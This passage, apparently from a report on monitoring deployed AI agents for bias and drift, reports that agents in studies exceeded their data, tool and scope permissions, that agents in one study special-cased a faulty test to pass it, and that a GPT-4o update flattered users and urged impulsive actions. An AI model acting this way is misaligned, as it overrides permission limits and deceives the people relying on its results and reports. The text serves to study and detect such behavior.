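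*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download and found that assertive, stereotypically masculine language in job advertisements lowered the models' recommendation scores for women, while coded exclusionary language lowered them for non-White candidates. The main cause was an explicit demographic label. Gao and colleagues gave only names, which may explain part of the disagreement. An employer could therefore widen a gap by rewriting its advertisements, even if the model stays the same.

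All three studies test single answers. A hiring agent that searches for candidates, writes to them and schedules interviews could introduce differences at each step, and small gaps could add up or cancel out.

### What New York's yearly audits can detect

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools audited every year and to publish a summary. According to the city's rule, as reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The main result is

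impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

The law requires audits to check combinations of race and sex, which helps reveal bias that checking each separately would hide. But *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that the audits cover no other protected characteristics, so they would miss a tool that began rejecting older or disabled applicants. They also measure how often each group is selected, not whether the selections are correct, so a tool could choose qualified women and unqualified men, or the reverse, with the same impact ratio.

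A ratio is also a poor measure of some changes over time. If the tool becomes stricter and selects 25% of men and 20% of women, the ratio stays at 0.8. A gap of 3 percentage points, the largest race gap that Gao and colleagues found, gives a ratio of 0.94 when the highest selection rate is 50% but 0.7 when it is 10%. For tools that give scores, the rule replaces the selection rate with the share of a group above the median score. About half of all applicants score above the median even if the tool starts giving everyone lower scores, and the share above the median does not show what happens near the cutoff an employer uses.

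Averaging over a year can hide a serious but temporary problem. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men all year, and 50% of women for nine months but only 30% for the other three. With a steady flow of applicants, the rate for women over the year is 45%, and the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.9. During those three months, the ratio is 0.6. The rule sets its deadline by the calendar and does not require a new audit when the vendor changes the model.

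*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published in 44 reports up to November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, so the audits do find disparities. But employers can pool their data, and readers often could not tell how much came from the company that posted the audit. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real applicants, and in some cases the auditor had produced the scores with a random-number generator.

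Comparing years was even harder. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some successors seemed to cover the same period as the earlier ones, and others mixed old and new data. Without version numbers, the researchers could not tell whether a ratio had changed because of the tool or the applicants. Some employers had also replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address, which removed the reference data needed to check for drift.

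Enforcement has also been "ineffective", according to a December 2025 state audit described in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the responsible city agency has since become more aggressive in general. But stricter enforcement would not make a yearly selection rate more informative about drift.

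### Missing demographic data

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each one. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Sometimes these applicants were the majority.

The researchers calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all x unknown applicants belonged to one group. If that group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, its true selection rate lies between

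s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose the tool selected 45 of 100 applicants known to be in a group, the highest rate in any group is 50%, and the group of 20 more applicants is unknown. The reported impact ratio is 0.9. If all 20 belonged to this group, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.75, if the tool rejected them all, to 1.08, if it selected them all. Under this kind of extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios across the audits could have been below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Changes in the share of unknown applicants can also mislead drift detection. If rejected applicants become less willing to state their race, the measured gap can change while the tool's decisions stay the same.

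A shop that handles refund requests normally has no record of its customers' ethnicity. It could ask them, but those who answer may differ from those who refuse. It could also infer ethnicity from names and addresses, but this is less accurate and many customers would probably resent it. When Keita and colleagues tested four LLMs on résumés, the models correctly identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants at least 98.5% of the time, but Native American applicants only 48% of the time and White applicants 8%. In most of the failures, the models answered that they could not tell. These résumés contained deliberate clues such as club memberships, so ethnicity would presumably be harder to identify from ordinary refund requests.

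Errors in the inferred groups make real gaps look smaller. If two groups are the same size and the method puts 20% of each in the wrong group, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6, provided the mistakes are unrelated to the agent's decisions. Detecting the smaller gap takes nearly three times as many cases. The measured gap would grow if the shop switched to a better method of inference, so it should recalculate the gap for the reference period with the new method before attributing the increase to the agent.

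Matched pairs avoid most of these problems because the shop assigns the names itself and needs no personal data. But they can't show how real customers fare, so the shop might still want to collect demographic data for a sample of requests and store it where the agent can't access it.

Publishing detailed results creates a privacy risk. New York's rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must still publish the group's number of applicants and selection rate. If a summary lists two applicants in a group and a selection rate of zero, anyone who knows that a particular person was one of them can tell that the tool rejected that person. Withholding results for such small groups protects their members' privacy, but it also hides the groups whose mistreatment is hardest to see in the overall results.

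## Studies of agents' steps and tool calls

An agent's final result is itself an aggregate, because it reduces a whole run to one verdict. Two versions of the refund agent can decide the same number of claims correctly even if one skips checks, escalates different customers or reads data without permission. Comparing their steps can reveal such changes, often with far fewer cases than comparing their results.

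Suppose the shop requires the agent to read a customer's refund history before it approves a claim above $100. After an update, the agent does this for 60% of such claims, down from 95%. The history matters only for the 2% of these claims that come from customers who already received a refund for the same item. If every skipped check on that 2% leads to a wrong approval, accuracy falls by 0.7 points (2% of 35). By the formula for comparing two rates, detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 89.3% takes about 30,000 claims per period, while detecting the fall in the checking rate takes fewer than 30.

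### Successful runs that went differently

*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) examined 1,294 successful runs of agents that operate ordinary computer programs by clicking and typing. It found that 51% of the runs contained a deviation from the task's path or a loop without progress. It also compared pairs of models that had succeeded at the same task under the same instructions. In 23% of the pairs, the two models' deviation rates differed by at least 0.2.

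*RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that book rides, gives examples of unnecessary steps in successful runs. One model made 25 tool calls, 18 more than the human reference, partly because it guessed at several places before using the destination the customer had given. Another model asked for the same address three times after the customer had twice told it to handle the matter.

Customer-service agents also break rules while reaching a correct result. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses language models to check each run against them. In tests on 424 runs of telecom, retail and airline agents, AgentPex found violations that the benchmark's score had missed.

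In one example, an airline agent helped a customer cancel two of seven reservations because of clashing flights. The benchmark gave full marks because the database ended in the correct state, but AgentPex gave 85 out of 100. The agent had broken style rules in four remarks and had combined a tool call with a message to the customer four times. It also never looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. The first two kinds of violation seem minor. The missing confirmation is more serious, but that step came from a plan AgentPex had generated from the customer's request, not from the airline's instructions.

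A change in an agent's steps does not necessarily make its results worse. *EnvOS* (2026) records whether agents return to a source or look up a policy again, but keeps these measures separate from success. Checking a value again does not guarantee a correct result, and an agent that already has the current value can be right without doing so.

### Comparing the steps of two versions

The simplest comparison is how often each version takes an action in a given situation, such as how often it reads the refund history when a claim exceeds $100. Raw tool counts, like other totals, can hide changes in these rates. Suppose the shop receives 800 small claims and 200 large ones each month. If the agent read the history for 80 small claims and 190 large ones in January, and for 150 small claims and 120 large ones in October, the log would show 270 lookups in both months.

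Comparing the two versions in situations late in a run takes more care, because the agent's earlier steps affect which cases reach them. As with slices, the shop can define situations by facts known when the request arrived, or it can show both versions the same recorded history.

Frequencies also leave out the order of the steps. An agent that pays a refund and then reads the customer's history makes the same calls as one that reads the history first. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) measures this with a premature action rate, the share of runs in which the agent attempts its first consequential action before completing the required investigation. Each run counts at most once, so a run that repeats the same call 40 times does not dominate the rate. AgentPex also checks for forbidden pairs of consecutive tool calls.

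*One Step at a Time* (2026) measures how predictable an agent is by the share of its runs that follow the most common sequence of tools. This share can stay the same when the sequence changes. For example, 70% of a shop's agent runs in January might look up the order, read the history and approve, while 70% in October look up the order and approve without reading the history. The shop would have to compare the sequences as well to detect the change.

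The measure covers only runs in which the agent called at least half of the expected tools, and the paper counts correct answers from the other runs separately. That count is useful because it shows how often an agent was right without following the procedure. But with four required tools, an agent could skip two every time and still be classed as following it.

### Grading each step with AgentEval

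*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) grades the quality of each step in a run. It represents the run as a directed acyclic graph, with arrows from each step to the later steps that use its output. Each step is one of five types: planning, choosing a tool, filling in its parameters, executing the call or writing up the results. GPT-4o scores each step from 1 to 5, and a score below 2.5 or 3, depending on the step's type, counts as a failure.

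AgentEval marks a failed step as a root cause if none of the steps that fed into it failed. Otherwise, it attributes the failure to whichever of those steps scored lowest. If the refund agent retrieved the wrong order, calculated the refund from it and paid that amount, the graph would show three failures with a single cause. In 450 test cases from customer service, data analysis and document processing, 63% of failures came from an earlier step.

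Human experts marked 195 failed steps in 150 of the runs. AgentEval found 89% of them. The same grader found 67% when it scored the steps without the graph, and 41% when it was given only the final output. The last comparison is somewhat unfair, since a grader of the final output can detect an earlier failure only if its effects are visible there.

To test the method on changes over time, Guo and colleagues simulated six kinds of update on each of three agents, for 18 combinations. AgentEval detected 94% of the regressions (its recall), and 88% of its alarms were real regressions (its precision). Grading only final outputs required four times as many test cases to reach the same statistical power. With so few combinations, one more miss or false alarm would change the recall or precision by several points.

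Precision in actual use is less certain. During a four-month pilot with 18 engineers, AgentEval flagged 23 regressions before release. The teams judged 8 to be genuine, 12 borderline and 3 false, so precision was between 35% and 87%, depending on how many of the borderline cases are counted as genuine. The pilot could not measure recall, because nobody knows how many regressions went unnoticed.

In one pilot case, a change to the document-processing agent raised average performance by 2 points but lowered it on long documents by 11. If long documents made up 15% of the cases, performance on the rest must have risen by about 4 points. The team found the problem only because the test suite included a separate set of unusual cases, so the team still needed slices even though it graded the agent's steps.

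Grades also miss when an agent switches from one acceptable action to another. If the refund agent starts offering replacements instead of money and the grader accepts both, the scores stay the same. The frequency of each action would show the change.

### Tests for agents whose runs vary

An agent's steps vary from run to run even without an update, so one run per version cannot show whether an update changed them. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) repeats each test and allows three verdicts. An agent passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for its success rate is at or above a chosen threshold, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. With a threshold of 85% and an observed success rate of 90%, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200.

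AgentAssay can save runs with the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the shop wants to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 80%, with at most a 5% chance of failing a good agent and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. The test keeps a running score that starts at zero:

after each success, subtract ln(0.9 / 0.8) = 0.12

after each failure, add ln(0.2 / 0.1) = 0.69

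The agent passes when the score reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches 2.89. Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. The test takes about 54 runs on average at either success rate, compared with about 100 for a fixed-size test.

Bhardwaj reports a larger saving of 78%, because the test always stopped after 22 runs. This is presumably a best case, since the success rate in that experiment was 100%. The sequential test compares the agent with a fixed standard rather than with its earlier version. To compare versions, AgentAssay uses Fisher's exact test and requires the decline to reach a minimum size.

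To detect changes that don't affect the success rate, Bhardwaj turns each run into a "behavioral fingerprint" of 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and whether it recovered from errors. Bhardwaj then compares the average fingerprints of two versions of the agent using Hotelling's T², which extends the t-test to several numbers at once. The more the fingerprints vary between runs of the same version, the larger the difference between the averages has to be for the test to detect it.

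This test raised an alarm in 86% of trials in which the success rate stayed at 100%. Elsewhere, the paper gives the figure as 79%. Bhardwaj calls this figure detection power, but the experiments with planted regressions were still in preparation, so there was no known change to detect and some of the alarms may have been false. The test compares averages, so opposite changes in different runs can cancel out. It may also raise an alarm just because the agent writes longer messages.

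### Permissions exceeded during a task

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* examines steps that a correct result can hide. It uses "drift" to mean that an agent exceeds its permissions within a task, not that its decision policy changes over time. Each of the 648 tasks has a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent writing a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for more background. A fixed rule checks every tool call against the task's list of violations.

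The study distinguishes four boundaries: the data an agent may access, the tools it may use, the scope of the request and the time for which it may keep acting. The table shows the share of tasks on which some of the 13 models crossed each boundary in at least one of four runs:

| | Any boundary | Data | Tools | Scope | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 72.9% | 57.4% | 18.9% | 23.0% | 22.2% |
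| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.2% | 54.2% | 18.7% | 16.2% | 20.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 56.5% | 43.3% | 13.2% | 13.7% | 12.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 35.0% | 26.4% | 9.3% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.1% | 9.8% | 6.7% | 9.4% | 9.4% |

The success rate does not show these differences. Qwen 3.5 397B completed 91.9% of its runs successfully and exceeded its permissions in 43.4%. The smaller Qwen 3.6 35B completed 92.5% successfully and exceeded its permissions in 60.5%. An owner who switched to the smaller model to save money would have seen the success rate rise slightly.

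Violations often recurred on the same tasks. The recurrence rate mentioned earlier, about 83–86% of runs on the affected tasks, applies only to the three models with the highest violation rates. For the other ten, it ranged from 44% to 77%. A single clean rerun is therefore weak evidence that a problem has gone away.

The rates do not show how common such violations are in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every task to include a temptation to commit a violation and kept only tasks in which two trial models committed one at least twice in eight runs. The rule can also undercount violations, because it would miss any new way of exceeding permissions that is not on its list.

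A falling violation rate can also conceal a drop in success. When the researchers ran Qwen 3.6 35B in a framework that separates planning from execution, violations fell from 61% to 8% of runs, but success among the runs without a violation fell from 94% to 23%. A model that does less has fewer chances to violate its permissions, so a monitor should also track the share of runs that succeed without a violation.

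### Rule-breaking across 44 model versions

*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) compared 44 versions from six model families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini. Each version worked as a programming agent on the same 20 small tasks, once with no pressure, once after supposed repeated failures and once under threat of replacement. One of the five automatic tests in each task contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass all five only by breaking the rules, usually by adding a special case for that test. Agents did so in 64% of the 2,640 runs.

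The model version explained 44.0% of the variation in whether a run broke the rules, while the task and the pressure together explained 5.2%. The tasks were all short and similar, so the task might matter more in ordinary work. Still, the share of runs that broke the rules changed greatly between some consecutive versions. It fell from 80% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 2% for Claude Opus 5, and from 97% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 57% for GPT-6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6.1 Sol. It rose from 32% for DeepSeek V3 to 95% for DeepSeek R1.

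The code passed the four valid tests in 99.1% of the runs that broke the rules and 98.4% of the others, so the ability to do the work hardly differed. A team that tracked only those four tests would have seen almost no change between versions. The share of runs that passed all five tests would have fallen from about 80% to 2% when Claude Opus 5 replaced Sonnet 5, and a team that tracked this figure might have gone back to the version that cheated.

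Ozer and colleagues did not establish why the rates fell. Developers may have trained the newer versions not to cheat, but those versions may also have recognized the tasks as tests.

### The Agent Stability Index

A monitor that tracks many aspects of an agent's steps can lose that detail by combining them into one number. Rath's Agent Stability Index, from *Agent Drift*, combines 12 measures in four categories:

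ASI = 0.30 C + 0.25 T + 0.25 I + 0.20 B

C stands for the consistency of responses, T for tool usage, I for coordination between agents, and B for behavioral boundaries, which cover output length, new kinds of errors and human interventions. Each category's score is the average of three measures that run from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. Each window covers 50 interactions, and an index below 0.75 for three consecutive windows counts as drift.

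Suppose all four categories score 0.90 and tool usage then falls to 0.35. The index falls by 0.25 × 0.55, to 0.76, which does not trigger an alarm. A single measure affects the index even less. If the measure for the order of tool calls fell from 0.90 to zero, the index would still be 0.825. Gains in other categories can also partly offset a drop. If tool usage fell to 0.35 while the other three categories rose to 1, the index would be 0.84.

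All of Rath's results, including a projected fall in task success from 87% to 51% in drifting systems, come from simulations. They do not show that the index detects drift in real agents or that 0.75 is a suitable threshold.

Other ways of combining scores give low values more influence. AgentPex caps its total at the lowest score among its critical checks, which would lower the index to 0.35 if tool usage counted as critical. AgentEval combines the scores of a run's steps with a weighted harmonic mean, which would give an index of 0.65 with Rath's weights. Instead of combining scores, the shop could simply chart the 12 measures separately, with stricter thresholds to limit false alarms.

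### Telling a changed grader from a changed agent

AgentPex and AgentEval both rely on language models as graders, so their scores depend on the grader as well as the agent. If the agent handles a share r of cases correctly, and the grader passes a share s of the correct cases and f of the incorrect ones, the reported pass rate is

m = r s + (1 − r) f

Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* warns about this mixture, but its formula omits the second term, the incorrect work that the grader passes. If s and f stay constant, m changes by s − f times the change in r. In Guo and colleagues' study, the grader flagged 89% of failed steps and 7% of acceptable ones, so it passed 93% of acceptable steps (s = 0.93) and 11% of failed ones (f = 0.11). With those rates, a 10-point decline in r would appear as an 8.2-point decline in m.

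The errors follow patterns, however. Guo and colleagues examined 156 steps on which GPT-4o, the grader, disagreed with most of the human experts. In 43% of them, the step was partly correct and the humans were more lenient. In another 31%, the humans used knowledge that was not in the record. If a new version of an agent produces more partly correct steps, the grader's scores may therefore fall even though people would not see a decline.

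Switching graders can also look like drift, even when the agent hasn't changed. AgentEval uses GPT-4o by default, with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B as fallbacks. In tests, Llama found 80% of the failed steps and wrongly flagged 13% of the acceptable ones. About 20% of the steps in the test data were failures. At that failure rate, GPT-4o would flag roughly 23% of all steps and Llama 26%, so an outage that forced a switch from GPT-4o to Llama could raise the reported failure rate by about 3 points.

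Re-marking old runs with the current grader helps separate the two causes. If the old grader is still available, the shop can also use it on the new runs. The results might look like this:

| Pass rate | January's runs | October's runs |
|---|---|---|
| January's grader | 90% | 88% |
| October's grader | 86% | 84% |

The dashboard shows a fall from 90% to 84%. Of those 6 points, 4 come from the grader and 2 from the agent or the mix of its cases. If the two graders' rows showed different changes between January and October, people would have to examine a sample of the runs.

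Even an unchanged grader can become less accurate as the agent's style changes. Ozer and colleagues used fixed keywords, such as "contradict" and "impossible", to find reports in which an agent told the user about the faulty test. A human coder then checked 120 reports. The keywords had missed disclosures in 11 of 83 reports from versions released before July 2026 and in 12 of 37 from later ones. The later versions more often described the problem in words not on the list. Re-marking old reports would not have revealed this, because the keywords would have given the same results.

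The shop therefore needs human verdicts on a random sample of runs from each period. These give separate estimates of s and f for January and October, and the shop can then work backward to the agent's accuracy:

r = (m − f) / (s − f)

For example, the grader might pass 80% of cases in both January and October. If s is 95% and f is 10% in January, the agent's accuracy is about 82%. If f rises to 30% by October because the agent's wrong answers have become more persuasive, its accuracy is only about 77%, a decline of 5 points with no change in the pass rate.

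Fixed rules are safer for anything the logs record exactly, such as whether the agent read the refund history before it paid. In Guo and colleagues' study, 47 handwritten rules found only 58% of the failed steps but wrongly flagged just 5% of the acceptable ones. The rules must stay the same between periods, though. AgentPex has a language model extract them anew for each run, so two identical runs could be checked against different rules. To compare January with October, the shop should extract the rules once, have an employee check them, and apply the same list to both months.

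## Company reports of degradation in deployed agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of faults and updates that made their products worse while most of their tests looked normal. Two of the three main cases involve Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands. The third involves ChatGPT, which at the time mainly answered messages, so this case is more useful for understanding monitoring than agents' actions.

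### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the systems that run its Claude models. The first began on August 5, 2025, when some requests for Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer inputs. Those requests got worse answers.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally made a model produce tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. The third was a bug in the software that prepares the models to run on those chips. It sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had solved the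 underlying problem.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | September 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| Wrong token selection | August 25–26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | September 4–12 |

The fault with the most recognizable symptom lasted about a week, while the misrouting lasted a month. The fix for the misrouting did not reach all of Anthropic's own platforms until September 16.

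Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints spiked that day, but the engineers did not immediately connect the two events.

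### Counting requests, hours or users

The misrouting looks trivial or serious depending on what one counts:

| Unit | Share affected |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 requests when the fault began | 0.8% |
| Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31 | 16% |
| Claude Code users with at least one misrouted message | about 30% |
| Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock platform, at the peak | 0.18% |
| Requests on Google's Vertex AI platform | under 0.0004% |

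Misrouting a small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each user makes many requests. If each new conversation has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a user who starts 45 conversations has a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted (1 − 0.992⁴⁵). After August 29 the chance per conversation was higher, so fewer conversations would have produced the same 30% chance. The 30% includes people with a single misrouted message, and Anthropic did not publish how many users had many.

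Some users were much worse off because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too. Suppose 125 conversations contain eight requests each, and 8 of the 1,000 requests go to the wrong server. If the system chose a server afresh for each request, the misrouted requests would typically be spread over about eight conversations. With perfectly sticky routing, all eight would be in the same conversation. The overall share is 0.8% in both cases. However, Anthropic notes that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It has much less chance to recover when every reply in a conversation comes from the wrong server.

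The period matters as well. Suppose that misrouting lowers a request's chance of success from 90% to 60%. At 0.8% of requests, overall success falls by 0.24 points, and by the formula for comparing two rates, detecting this takes about 250,000 graded requests per period. At 16%, it falls by 4.8 points, and about 740 are enough. A daily average would blur the worst hour, though. If the other 23 hours of August 31 had stayed at 0.8%, the share for the whole day would have been only 1.4%. (The real figure was probably higher, since the neighboring hours must have been bad too.)

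For the refund agent, the shop could therefore track the share of decisions that are wrong, the share of customers who receive at least one wrong decision in a month, and the share who receive several. The last of these is the most likely to reveal a sticky fault.

### Why the 2025 evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. These steps did not catch the degradation users were reporting. The company attributes this to evaluations that were too noisy and to Claude's ability to recover from single errors, which can keep benchmark scores from falling.

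The faults were also hard to reproduce. The third fault depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Engineers never reproduced this fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints did not point to any single cause.

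A test on a correctly configured server cannot detect that customers' requests are going to other servers. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, partly to catch this kind of error. Monitoring each server type as a separate slice might also have helped. Server type is a safe way to define slices because the agent's decisions do not affect which server handles a request. But a shop that rents the model usually cannot see which server handled its requests, so only the provider can do this monitoring.

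### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, Claude Code users again complained that its quality had declined. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product around the model. Developers who called the model directly were unaffected.

| Change | In effect | Cases affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 sessions on the default setting |
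| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions with those models that had been idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to be brief | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 sessions |

The first two changes overlapped for 12 days, and none of the three was in effect between April 10 and April 16. Someone who worked without breaks would have dated the decline differently from someone who returned to old sessions. Together, the changes looked like broad but inconsistent degradation.

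Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately, because at the high setting the agent sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests of the medium setting detected slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company judged the decline worth accepting, made medium the default, and announced the change inside the product. When users complained, Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people left it on medium, and after further complaints the company reversed the decision.

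A programming error caused the deletion of reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps a record of the model's reasoning so that the reasons for earlier edits and tool calls remain available. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an idle hour, engineers wanted to clear the old reasoning once. Instead, the program cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared. The agent continued with less and less record of its reasons, so it became forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

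This error got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions left idle, which short automated tests rarely include. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the error in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

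Measuring resumed sessions separately would have isolated the affected cases. The company's cost data probably also contained evidence of the fault. Deleting old reasoning changed the start of each request, so the system could no longer reuse stored computation from the previous one. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. A drop in the reuse rate after idle periods could have pointed to the fault without anyone grading the agent's work.

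Some customers looked for evidence in their own records. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first toward editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. A refund agent that stopped reading the customer's history before paying would leave the same kind of evidence. The symptoms fit the causes Anthropic gives, though its account does not confirm everything in the audit.

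### Removing prompt lines one at a time

The third change was a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, found no decline in its chosen evaluations, and released it alongside the new Opus 4.7 model. A user who noticed worse results could easily have blamed the new model.

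During the investigation, engineers ran ablations, removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations than before. The model and test cases stay the same, so any difference beyond noise comes from the missing line. In one evaluation, the brevity instruction lowered results by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it.

The number of cases such a test needs depends on how noisy the results are. If the 3% means 3 percentage points and the line changes 12% of results, a paired comparison needs about 1,040 cases to detect the drop reliably. Testing many lines on several evaluations also produces some drops by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation here because the same drop appeared in two models. InfoQ overstates the result by calling it a 3% drop in quality, because the drop appeared in one evaluation and Anthropic does not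 give the results of the others.

Testing one line at a time can also miss harm that lines cause in combination. Anthropic found that the brevity instruction did harm together with other prompt changes. Suppose a refund agent's prompt contains two lines that each lead it to skip the customer's history. If the shop removes only one, the agent still skips the history because of the other, so each line looks harmless. To find the problem, the shop would have to remove both lines together or compare the whole current prompt with an older one.

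Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence. More of its employees will also use the public version.

### The GPT-4o update that testers liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release:

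- Offline evaluations, including those of the model's behavior, generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy, although the company had research under way on related problems.
- In a randomized live comparison, a small number of users tried the new model. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. People seemed to like the new version.
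- Expert testers talked with the model at length. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but some felt that its behavior was slightly off.

OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and went ahead with the rollout, completing it on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. It began restoring the old version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

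Dilution may have contributed, but the main problem was that the company measured the wrong thing. A randomized comparison can correctly show that people prefer the new answers without detecting that those answers are bad for them. Similarly, a refund agent that approves every claim, including invalid ones, would score very well in a customer survey.

The update's training made this worse because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, so the live comparison partly measured what the training had taught the model to produce. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually.

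Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and live comparisons overrule its testers. OpenAI now agrees that testers' doubts can be a reason to block a release. However, this is one case seen in hindsight, and OpenAI does not report how often its testers have had a bad feeling about an update that turned out to be fine. If that happens often, giving them a veto would stop many harmless updates along with the rare bad one. To block fewer of these harmless updates, OpenAI could instead turn a tester's vague impression into a specific test. For sycophancy, it could submit the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and compare the model's verdicts.

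Rare harms matter at ChatGPT's scale. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and acknowledged that a single default could not suit them all. A problem affecting one user in a thousand would have reached half a million people each week while barely changing an average rating.

### Heavy users and typical users

Even a correct average of the right quantity can miss a change concentrated among the heaviest users. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, many users of Codex, its programming agent, found that they reached their usage limits much sooner. According to Xu and Wu, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said publicly that the team had focused on average and median usage before the launch and had missed cases in the long tail where usage was much higher.

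Xu and Wu's own experiment shows how this can happen. On their instruction-following tasks, they counted the tokens that each request used:

| Tokens per request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 992 | 1,118 | +13% |
| Mean | 1,357 | 1,847 | +36% |
| 95th percentile | 3,339 | 5,613 | +68% |

Someone who watched only the median would have seen a modest increase. All three figures fell on the knowledge questions, so the total also depended on the type of work.

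Schmalbach, a heavy Codex user, reported a larger change in *GPT-5.6 Sol Uses Twice the Tokens of GPT-5.5*, which compares local logs from two 14-day periods with about 1,700 sessions each. Average use rose 125%, from 7.30 million to 16.45 million tokens per session. The sessions were different, so a change in the work may explain part of the increase, but a typical user might never have noticed a change this large.

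A summary by Latent Space, an AI newsletter, lists the fixes that Sottiaux announced. OpenAI cut the amount of text the model could consider at once from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens, reversed some experimental changes to reasoning effort, and reduced excessive use of helper agents at the higher effort settings. Most of these fixes would matter little to someone with short, simple tasks. For example, only very long sessions come near the 272,000-token limit.

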